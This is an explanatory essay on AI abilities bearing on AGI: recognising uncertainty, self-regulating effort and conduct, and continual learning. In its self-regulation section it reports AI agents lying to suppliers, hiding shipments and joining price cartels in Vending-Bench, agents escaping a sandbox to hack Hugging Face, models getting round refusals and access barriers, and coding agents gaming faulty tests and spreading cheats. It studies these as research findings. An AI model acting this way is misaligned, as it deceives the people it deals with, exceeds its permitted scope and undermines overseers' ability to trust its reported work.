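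The models' written reasoning sometimes included a note that information was missing, but the final answer then used an invented value as if the problem had stated it. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved but often don't tell the user. This fits the guessing argument, because if almost every training problem has an answer and only the right answer earns a reward, training doesn't reward a model for pointing out that a problem is faulty.

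*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) still found this weakness in the models it tested. They tended to do worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and reasoned about them for at least as long. Changing the reward to favour shorter reasoning helped, at least in models with 4 to 8 billion weights. This is encouraging, but the largest models may not respond the same way.

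Other questions have answers that change over time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current or missed a policy change. A model with fixed weights can't discover such a change by examining its own confidence. It has to look the answer up, so it needs to detect when its information may be outdated.

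### Finding one's own mistakes

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Jie Huang and colleagues, found that when models were asked to check their own reasoning without outside help, their answers generally didn't improve and sometimes got worse. Many researchers in 2023 had hoped that this kind of review would be enough to improve answers, but some earlier successes had depended on telling the model when its answer was right, so that it stopped revising.

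A model can lower its score by reviewing its own answers. Suppose it gets 80 out of 100 questions right. On review, it spots half of its 20 mistakes and fixes half of those, a gain of 5. It also changes a tenth of its right answers to wrong ones, a loss of 8, and finishes with 77. A weaker model with 40 right answers and the same reviewing skill would gain 15 and lose 4. As models improve, they therefore have to get better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, or self-review will do more harm than good.

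Since then, reasoning models have learned to check steps along the way. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word letter by letter and found the one D. Such checking works when the evidence is in front of the model, but it can't help a model recall a birthday it never learned.

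The Nature study shows how much a model can do on factual questions without outside help. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If not, the software declined to answer. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
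|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers (30 points), but it also removed 7 points of correct ones. So these models' answers contain a good deal of information about when they are wrong, which the models don't use by default. The check misses any mistake that a model makes the same way twice.

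Repairing errors was much harder than detecting them. When the models weren't allowed to decline, each had to choose the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by only one or two points. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that self-correction lowered accuracy, but they tested reasoning, whereas these were questions of fact, so the results don't show directly how much self-correction has improved.

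An outside check changes the problem. A programmer's tests show a model that its code has failed, often with the line where it went wrong, and a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. The model no longer has to judge its own work. Suppose it solves a problem on 30% of attempts. If a checker can recognise a correct solution and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a chance of

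1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

Without a checker, the model may well produce a correct solution and then pick a different one. Checkers are a large part of why AI has advanced so fast in programming and mathematics, so results there are a poor guide to how well a model reviews a legal opinion or a business plan. Even with a good checker, code can pass every test and still do something the customer didn't want, and a proof checker can verify a theorem that isn't the one the mathematician had in mind.

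### Ability or incentive?

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucination is mainly a matter of incentives, so companies can fix much of it by changing what they reward. It says hallucinations are not inevitable, since models can abstain. Results for two small models in *KGHaluBench* give this view some support. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered 38.8% of questions acceptably, so they seem to know about the same amount. But Gemma gave false answers to 58.7% of the questions and Llama to 30%, because Llama declined far more often. The two-answer check and Moon's correction for overconfidence also give some support, since both used information the models already had.

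Incentives don't fully explain why models fail to recognize when they are uninformed or wrong. The frontier models of 2025 still answered too often when told the exact penalty for an error. Defenders of the incentive view can fairly reply that a sentence in the instructions can't undo habits from months of training. It is harder for them to explain why a model's confidence can be reliable on one set of questions and unreliable on another, or why a model that can tell its two answers apart gains so little from choosing between them. The gap seems to come mostly from incentives on questions of fact, but more from a lack of ability when models judge unfamiliar subjects or look for errors in reasoning without a checker.

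The four questions about missing capabilities give a fairly mild verdict on this one.

AGI would need some ability to tell when it is uninformed or wrong, though not perfect self-knowledge, since people bluff and misremember too. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems, and a worker whose every statement needs checking isn't autonomous. The standard should depend on the job, because an error rate that is tolerable in a first draft could be disastrous in a prescription.

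Frontier models can partly distinguish questions they can answer correctly from those they can't, and some now decline nearly all the factual questions they would get wrong.

A scaffold, the software built around a model, can often help it tell when it is uninformed or wrong. Running code, searching for sources and comparing repeated answers all help, though comparing two answers takes three requests to the model instead of one. When software applied a 50% threshold to a corrected confidence figure from Moon's small models, it answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. The same models answered 7% when they decided for themselves whether to use the "I abstain" option.

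The gap is closing quickly on factual questions, though less because models are better at recognising what they don't know than because they know more. Progress on work with no outside check is much harder to measure.

Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that generality requires the ability to tell when one is uninformed or wrong, 50% sure that systems lack enough of this ability, 40% sure that no scaffold can make up the difference and 50% sure that progress is slow. The chance that this weakness delays AGI is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 9%. The second and third figures would have to be much higher for long tasks, because a system must also act on its doubts by stopping or asking. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) cites a test of when agents should hold back, in which the best of 17 frontier models scored 59.5%.

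## Can they regulate their own effort and conduct?

Psychologists treat noticing a problem and acting on it as separate abilities. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide thinking into an object level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which keeps a model of how the work is going. Monitoring passes information from the object level to the meta-level, and control lets the meta-level start, continue or stop work at the object level. Nelson and Narens call a mechanism that monitors without controlling anything "spylike". Reasoning models that note a missing fact and then invent it in their answer come close to that description.

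Self-regulation means steering one's own effort, strategy and conduct towards a goal, which takes monitoring and control. A student revising for an exam decides how well she needs to know each item, studies it, and moves on when she thinks she knows it well enough. If she overestimates how well she knows it, she stops too early. In an experiment Nelson and Narens describe, college students studied each item once, for as long as they needed to be sure of recalling it, and later recalled only 49% of the items. The human standard for self-regulation is therefore not very high.

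Researchers can test whether an AI system spends effort in proportion to difficulty, drops a strategy that isn't working, stops when it should, asks for help, sticks to a goal for days, and stays within the task it was given.

### Effort

A reasoning model's effort is easy to measure because the model writes out its reasoning in tokens. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that models tend to reason too much about simple problems and too little about complex ones. On trivial problems, they can write tens or hundreds of times as much as a model without reasoning training, with almost no gain in accuracy. As reasoning gets longer, accuracy often rises and then falls.

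One cause of the fall is that models keep reasoning after they reach a right answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) measured how much reasoning a model needed to reach a right answer and what happened when it continued. Models often replaced an early right answer with a wrong final one.

Models also abandon promising approaches too soon. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and contained 418% more changes of approach, or about 1.6 times as many changes per token. The switching may not have caused the errors, since a hard problem can produce both.

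A model can avoid one of these faults by committing the other, so *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) scores both. Some of its questions are so easy that long reasoning adds nothing, and others need it. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two results, which stays low if either is low. A model that scored 0.9 on the easy part and 0.3 on the hard part would get

2 × 0.9 × 0.3 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45,

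compared with an ordinary average of 0.6. No model did well on both parts, though the test dates from August 2025 and newer models may do better.

Developers have responded in several ways. GPT-5 launched with a router, a program that sent each request either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning one. Many models now have an effort setting that customers can choose, and some also adjust how much they reason to suit the request. Experiments that rewarded small models for shorter reasoning showed that training can help too.

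Published scores don't always show how well a model chooses how much effort to use. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the best score the model achieved on each test at any effort setting, so the figures don't show whether the model would have chosen that setting itself. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, while taking about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. Astra is clearly more efficient on average, but an average can't show whether it saves its effort for the hard tasks.

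### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tests whether agents can keep to a goal over a long period. In its Vending-Bench simulation, an agent runs a vending machine for a year. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) recounts that early in the project Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to contact the FBI after becoming convinced that someone had hacked its bank account. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline.

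The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, starts the agent with $500 and charges it $2 a day. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate by email and keep its vending machine stocked. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens, far more than fits in a million-token context window, so the agent depends on its notes.

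Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports these September results. The remarks on collusion come from a version of the benchmark in which agents run competing vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
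| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; rejected collusion about thirty times |

Astra's balance is about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could reach, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best score has risen by about $822 a month. At that pace it would take another

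($63,000 − $15,515) ÷ $822 ≈ 58 months

to reach $63,000, or until the summer of 2031. But this gap may have little to do with self-regulation. Andon Labs found that the top models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline. They seem to have mostly solved the problem of staying on task, and what remains may be a lack of business skill.

Claude Fable 5.2 did badly in a different way. It suspected all year that it was in a test and came twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It took a supplier's collapse for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. Its orders were also too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It was right about being in a test, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would run a real vending machine.

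Real businesses have been harder. By the end of 2025 the best models could run an actual vending machine at a profit, technews reports, but a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm that agents have run since April 2026 were still losing money in September. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets agents think up and run businesses with real money. All fifteen businesses it lists are losing money, and they have made twelve sales in total. New businesses often lose money at first, so these losses are only weak evidence against the agents.

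The lying is a failure of conduct, not persistence. Andon Labs told the agents that only their bank balance would count, and most of them used dishonest means to increase it. Opus 5.5 once reduced the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged the lower amounts. Astra earned the most without lying, so lying wasn't necessary for success.

### Staying within the task

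Outlook Business reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models. They had been working on hard problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark where a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test designed after this incident. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second flag in the surrounding test software, where it was easier to reach but outside the task. A well-behaved model should leave the second flag alone, even if its permitted attempts keep failing.

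Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, according to OpenAI's launch announcement. The system card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its target. It solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately and finished the rest without a flag.

OpenAI had penalised cheating when it arose in other training tasks but hadn't built training exercises to match this test, so the result is evidence that Astra's restraint carries over to situations it wasn't trained on. The evidence is limited because the test covers only two planted services, and a model may behave better than usual when a situation looks like a test. The software company MindStudio describes other simulated hacking exercises in which Astra went outside the permitted scope in 2 of 500 runs, even after testers made the rules more explicit.

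Astra's restraint also varies with the situation. The table shows further results from the system card, the first two at maximum reasoning effort.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a second model's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused unintended harm in deliberately tricky office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
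| The same tasks, with rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

One model never attacked a planted flag but looked for a way around nearly one in five access barriers, so a perfect score on one test of restraint poorly predicts restraint on another. The barriers were mostly low-stakes, though, and some people would also try another route.

The last row concerns asking for help. Written rules on when to pause for the user's approval more than halved Sol's rate of harm but hardly changed Astra's. Astra may already pause when it should, since OpenAI says it asks questions when the answer could change the outcome and waits for a reply before consequential decisions.

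### Cheating that spreads

An agent's conduct can also depend on what its teammates do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test, and told agents that couldn't complete the task to write "ABORT" and explain why. Only 7% of the agents that worked alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared file.

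A single sentence could have a large effect on whether agents cheated. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams without that sentence and with nothing in the shared file, 4 of 68 did.

Rejecting the cheats only partly solved the problem. A reviewer running GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model as the workers, approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 also cheated. The model was good at recognising cheating when it reviewed code but poor at keeping itself from cheating when it had a task to finish.

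Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. With one cheater in an unlabelled file, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut that number to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

These figures don't apply to language models in general. Luna accounts for about 80% of the agents, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. People also break rules more readily when they see others do it, and there was no human comparison group, so we can't tell whether a team of programmers would have cheated less.

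Similar behaviour has appeared without a planted cheat. In a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 agents were told not to cheat while proving mathematical theorems. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one found a way to fool the checker. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, so other agents found the trick there. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, according to tbreak, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

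### Regulation from outside

Some of the control in these examples came from outside the model. OpenAI's Auto-review feature has a second model check an agent's riskier commands. OpenAI reports that Auto-review cut Sol's rate of bad outcomes on a computer-use safety test from 22.0% to 4.3%, close to Astra's 2.4% without the feature. Astra's rate with it was 1.8%. Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI also believes its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

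Whether this counts as self-regulation depends on what one includes in the system. Nelson and Narens require two levels with information passing between them, but they don't require both levels to be in one neural network. If a company sells an agent and its automated reviewer as one product, the product regulates itself. But if a person must approve each purchase, the product isn't autonomous in the sense of OpenAI's charter. Someone who defines AGI by the abilities of a single mind could reasonably exclude the automated reviewer as well.

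An automated reviewer is also better at blocking a bad action than at choosing a good one. It can stop an agent from deleting a database, but it would need much the same judgement as the agent to see that three weeks of work had gone in the wrong direction.

### Goals of its own

A deeper objection is that self-regulation requires a self with its own goals. *Metacognitive aspects of memory* (2007) describes the meta-level as steering thought "towards one's own goals", but today's AI agents mostly get their goals from users.

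But most employees get their goals from someone else too. The student revising for an exam didn't choose to take it, but she adopted the goal of passing, worked out what that required and judged her progress against it. A vending agent does the same when it turns "make money" into finding a cheaper supplier. Doing a wide range of paid work seems to require adopting goals and breaking them down, but not originating them. Choosing which scientific problem deserves ten years of effort may require more, so the objection is stronger against definitions of AGI that require great discoveries.

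The agents don't seem to lack drive either. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to both being overeager to finish the task and reading the instructions too permissively. Stronger drives could easily make this misbehaviour worse.

### Whether this gap delays AGI

Autonomous work clearly requires self-regulation, and the standard rises with the length of the work. Suppose an agent causes unintended harm in 3% of tasks, as Astra did on OpenAI's deliberately tricky set. Over 50 such tasks, if they are independent, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is

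1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%.

Ordinary tasks are much safer than these, but a rate that is acceptable in an assistant may be far too high in an agent that works alone for months.

Models can regulate their own effort and conduct, but they do so unevenly. Opus 5.5 reported every faulty test to its supervisors but lied to its suppliers. A scaffold can supply much of the missing restraint, but less of the judgement about when to change course.

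Progress has been fast but uneven. Astra's conduct was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol's. But three weeks after Astra's launch, Andon Labs tested GPT-6 Sol, which was the first GPT model the company had seen lie to suppliers.

A sceptic might be 95% sure that generality requires self-regulation, 60% sure that systems lack enough of it, 50% sure that no scaffold can make up the difference and 40% sure that progress is slow. Together, those figures give about an 11% chance that this gap delays AGI. That risk overlaps with the 9% for systems failing to recognise when they are uninformed or wrong, because an agent that can't detect that it is failing can't judge when to stop.

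## Can they keep learning after training?

If a manager tells an employee in March not to lie to suppliers, the employee will still remember in June. The same instruction would affect GPT-6 Sol only while it stayed in the model's context window or a program kept putting it back. Live learning, which researchers call continual learning, is lasting improvement from experience while a system is in use. It is the ability sceptics most consistently say is missing, and its absence explains GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage in the ten-ability test.

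### Why a released model doesn't learn from its users

A model answers by combining the user's text with its weights, which stay the same. To learn from the exchange, a separate training program would have to compare the answer with a better one, work out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust it. Companies normally run such a program later, when they train a new version, rather than during live conversations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes that the public knows little about how often that happens.

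Companies have good reasons to keep the weights fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that if every user rating changed the weights, malicious users could easily teach the model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is the loss of its certification. Benchmark reports, safety reviews and customers' own tests all apply to one set of weights, so someone has to repeat the tests when the weights change. Updating shared weights also puts privacy at risk, because the model might learn one customer's plans and reveal them to another.

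There are four main ways for a system to learn after release despite this.

| Route | What lasts | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Longer context | Everything in the window, word for word | Everything, once the window fills or the session ends |
| Notes and retrieval | Whatever the model wrote down or the software can search | Whatever nobody wrote down or thinks to look up |
| Periodic retraining | General lessons from many users | Months of delay, and most of what is particular to one workplace |
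| Updating weights during use | Potentially skills as well as facts | Often some older knowledge, and the value of earlier tests |

### Longer contexts and better notes

Models do learn within a session. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, describes writing an essay with a language model passage by passage. Its first suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result, it made good suggestions for the next one. By the end of the session, the model had lost what it had learned about his style.

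The simplest remedy is to keep a single session running indefinitely. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dario Amodei said that a million tokens can hold days of human learning, and that longer contexts are an engineering problem. The software has to keep intermediate results for every earlier token in the chips' memory, which is expensive. A model trained on short contexts may also do worse on long ones.

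How long a million-token context window lasts depends on the work. An employee who reads and writes 30,000 tokens a day would fill it in 33 working days and use under four million tokens in six months. But the agents in Vending-Bench produced 60 to 100 million tokens in a simulated year, so a million tokens covers only four to six days of running a vending machine.

Models have become much better at finding things in a long context. In one test from OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, the model must find a particular item among eight very similar ones in a long conversation. With 512,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. But this test measures recall, and a model could recall every correction it was given and still perform badly.

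Notes have no length limit, but they leave things out. Patel found that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, often reversed an improvement they had worked out together because the session summary omitted the reason for it. OpenAI concedes that summaries can omit why a fix failed or how a component behaves. In its Codex programming tool, Astra can now keep notes from one context window to the next and search the full text of earlier windows. This largely answers Patel's complaint, provided something prompts the agent to search for the missing detail.

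Stored experience can improve an agent's performance even when the model's weights don't change. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents a store of feedback from earlier use. In one run of 23 tasks, with four attempts at each, Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 92 attempts without the store and 22 with it. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 13 to 19. The weaker model gained far more, but both still failed more than three-quarters of the time with the store. Claude Sonnet 5 also did slightly worse on two tasks that it had sometimes completed without it.

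### How new learning damages old

Updating the weights would avoid the limits of notes, but it runs into catastrophic forgetting, which psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. A model with only two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the model multiplies two inputs by its two weights and adds the results:

output = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂.

Suppose a model multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. It has learned task A, which is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, and its weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. Now it trains on task B, which is to answer 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Because the second input is 0, w₂ has no effect on the answer, so training changes only w₁. Raising w₁ to 3 solves task B, but the model now answers 3 + 1 = 4 on task A instead of 2.

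The model could have learned both tasks, since w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 solves them together. Training on task B didn't find that solution because nothing in the new data penalised errors on task A. Training will find it if the developer mixes in some old examples, which is called replay. Replay is harder in a large model that has learned from trillions of tokens, because nobody knows in advance which old abilities new training will damage.

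O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured forgetting one fact at a time. They invented facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C" and trained them into a small open model, one after another. In some runs they repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and in others they used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. They tested the model with new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

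After being taught twenty facts, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. When the researchers instead put the relevant fact in the original model's prompt, it answered 91% correctly under more lenient marking, so prompting still worked much better than training.

Whether a fact was retained depended on how the researchers taught later facts. In a second experiment, they taught one fact, then ten more, and varied the method for each.

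| How they taught the original fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching a fact well therefore did not make it any safer from careless teaching later. This is a problem for models that learn while in use, because the developer can't control what users teach them next.

The model retained some of the knowledge it appeared to have forgotten. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the probability it assigned to a plain statement of each fact. When the model had been taught a fact by repetition but now failed every question about it, the statement typically kept 69% of the probability increase from learning. So some forgetting may be a failure to use knowledge the weights still contain, and researchers might be able to recover it.

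### Losing the ability to learn

Networks that learn for a long time can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues, published in Nature in 2024. They trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, then another two, and so on for thousands of pairs. With ordinary training, accuracy on a new pair fell from as much as 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers.

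A network starts with random weights, so its units respond to different things and training can build on whichever prove useful. Over time, some units stop responding to any input. Training can adjust a unit's incoming weights only when the unit responds, so these units stay inactive. Other units become duplicates of one another. The weights also tend to grow, so an adjustment of the usual size changes the network's behaviour less.

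Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, a small change to the standard training algorithm. It keeps a running estimate of how useful each unit is, based on how strongly it responds and how heavily later units depend on it. Periodically, it gives one of the least useful units new random incoming weights. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the reset doesn't disturb the network's answers, and protects the unit from another reset until it has had time to learn. Networks trained this way kept learning through thousands of tasks.

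Sutton says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that all learning is continual and that only a "weird" field would need a special name for it. He also claims that these ideas can cure catastrophic forgetting, but the Nature experiments showed only that a network could keep learning new tasks, not that it could remember old ones. The networks were also tiny compared with a frontier language model.

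### Methods that update the weights

Self-adapting language models (SEAL), a 2025 method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a model write its own study notes. The model reads a passage and lists things that follow from it. A program trains the model's weights on that list and then tests the model without the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards the kinds of notes that lead to better test results. A model with 7 billion weights answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passages alone and 47.0% after adding its own notes. Its own notes helped slightly more than notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. This fits O'Neill and colleagues' finding that models learn facts better from varied restatements. But SEAL did not solve forgetting, and the model got worse at earlier passages after successive updates.

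Google's Nested Learning, also from 2025, changes the network itself. It treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In the test model, Hope, some memory layers update often as the model reads and others update rarely. The fast layers can absorb new information, while the slow ones preserve what the model learned earlier. Hope did better than standard designs of similar size at language and long-context tasks, but its largest version had only 1.3 billion weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post about such methods, observed that no frontier model could yet keep learning by updating its weights. In its launch announcement, OpenAI attributes Astra's memory in Codex to notes and search.

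In test-time training, a model keeps training on whatever it is reading. S&P Global (2026) describes a version from Nvidia, TTT-E2E, that predicts each next token of the context and updates its weights as it goes. The weights then hold a compressed version of the text, which can remove the need to store every token. The model does learn in its weights, but the learning doesn't always last. In-place TTT, a related method, discards its updates before the next input.

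The broadest comparison so far is *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), which tested eight methods on the same open model with 8 billion weights. In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then about biology. GEPA, which improves the model's written instructions without changing its weights, raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. SDFT, which trains the model on new material while pulling it towards its own earlier answers, was the only method that left the model at or above its starting level in all three areas.

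Different methods did best in two other experiments. In one, the model had to learn facts that changed on Wikipedia from month to month while keeping those that stayed the same. In the other, the model read six years of company filings in order and predicted whether each company's shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days.

| Method | Changing facts | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA (rewrites instructions) | Best on new facts, at 0.24, but unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | Got worse on later years |
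| SDFT (stays close to earlier answers) | Unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 | Rose to about 62% on later years |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | Learned some new facts without the same loss of old ones | Got worse on past and later years |
| In-place TTT (discards its updates) | Hardly changed | No better than before training |

SDFT's cautious updates helped when the signal was mostly noise and hurt when a fact had really changed. Reinforcement learning showed the reverse pattern, because misleading rewards reinforced the wrong behavior. A purchasing agent would need to handle both cases, dropping last month's price at once but not changing its whole strategy after one late delivery. None of the methods distinguished between these situations. Even the best score on new facts was low, though larger models or models that reason before answering might do better. The share-price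 result is also weak evidence of learning, since a model could beat 50% by predicting "rise" more often in a rising market.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging but narrower. It describes a service that stores an agent's experiences and keeps training on them while the agent works. Each situation came up only once, as it would in a real job. On one adversarial task, updating the weights led to less forgetting and better results on later situations than keeping everything in the context, and replaying stored experiences mattered a great deal.

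*In-Cell Learning* tries to avoid the certification problem by limiting each update to a range that leaves the compressed weight file unchanged. A customer might reasonably object that the model's behaviour matters more than the file, because if the model answers differently after learning, the old test results may no longer describe it.

### Learning a game in ten minutes

ARC-AGI-3 is the best available test of learning within a session, because nobody tells the player the controls, the rules or the goal. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not chosen for puzzle skill, and people could solve every game. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

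Astra's best scores at any effort setting were 62.7% with the notes-only scaffold and 99.9% with the one that preserved its reasoning. With both scaffolds at the high setting, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%, respectively. Its score fell as low as 17.5% with notes alone, but with its reasoning preserved it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to none.

Astra also learned the games efficiently. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because a program can often win by trying everything. This result is strong evidence against the view that language models can't learn anything really new without huge amounts of practice. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, and by that definition the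 result is better evidence of intelligence than any exam score.

However, the evidence is limited to short sessions. ARC Prize's human players attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, or around ten minutes each. The rules of a game never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the player sees that result immediately. In contrast, someone learning to manage a sales team may wait months to find out whether a decision was good, and by then the market may have changed.

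Astra's weights also stayed the same from the first game to the last. The comparison between the two scaffolds is the most relevant part for longer work, because an agent that works for months can't keep all its reasoning in the context and has to depend on notes, summaries and searches. When Astra had to choose what to write down, it lost more than a third of its score even in short games. It might have done better with searchable records, and the 99.9% run used some summaries too. But a good result within a session doesn't show that an agent can preserve what it learned in notes.

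### Does a worker have to learn on the job?

Patel bases his argument on his own attempts to delegate work to AI. By June 2025 he had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast, for tasks such as choosing clips and tidying transcripts. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, but it bothered him more that they never improved, whereas his human editors got better by noticing what he and his audience liked. He estimated that if AI progress stopped then, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear, because a system that can do many of a job's tasks still can't become good at the job.

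Amodei replied that a model might not need to learn the way an editor does. It could read every past interview, the history of edits and the audience's comments, and ask the staff questions. In programming, he said, a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read it into its context. He said that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. In his view, broad training and learning within the context "may just be enough" to reach what he calls a country of geniuses.

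Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code serves as a memory. Both men seem to be right about their own examples. A model can catch up quickly where a company has written down what it knows. A podcast's edit history shows which clips the editor cut, but often not why. Companies could write down more of their reasons, and would have a strong incentive to if it let them use cheaper labour.

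An AI can leave working programs in its notes for a later session to run. Patel's saxophone comparison, in which each new pupil has only the teacher's notes on earlier failures, overlooks this advantage. In an ARC-AGI-3 run with a more elaborate scaffold, ARC Prize watched Astra write a program to find its way through a maze, then others to deal with guards and moving patrols as it met them. Saved programs help with skills that a model can turn into code, but they help less with judging what an audience will find funny.

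A commentary in the newsletter Interconnects called Patel's problem "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" and predicted that by 2027, better handling of context would make models seem to adapt quickly. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, although part of its proposal is an untested sketch.

Patel drew the opposite conclusion in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He observed that companies were training models in specific skills, such as making PowerPoint slides, which would be unnecessary if they expected models to learn those skills at work. But a company might train models this way even if they could learn well at work, since it can teach a skill once and give it to every copy. Employers also prefer to hire people who can already use the software.

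In the same month, Patel expected companies to release something they would call continual learning during 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Amodei saw a good chance of solving the problem within one or two years. By November 2026, Patel had come to expect superintelligence by 2030, as he explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He still holds that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and that people who think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work are "totally wrong".

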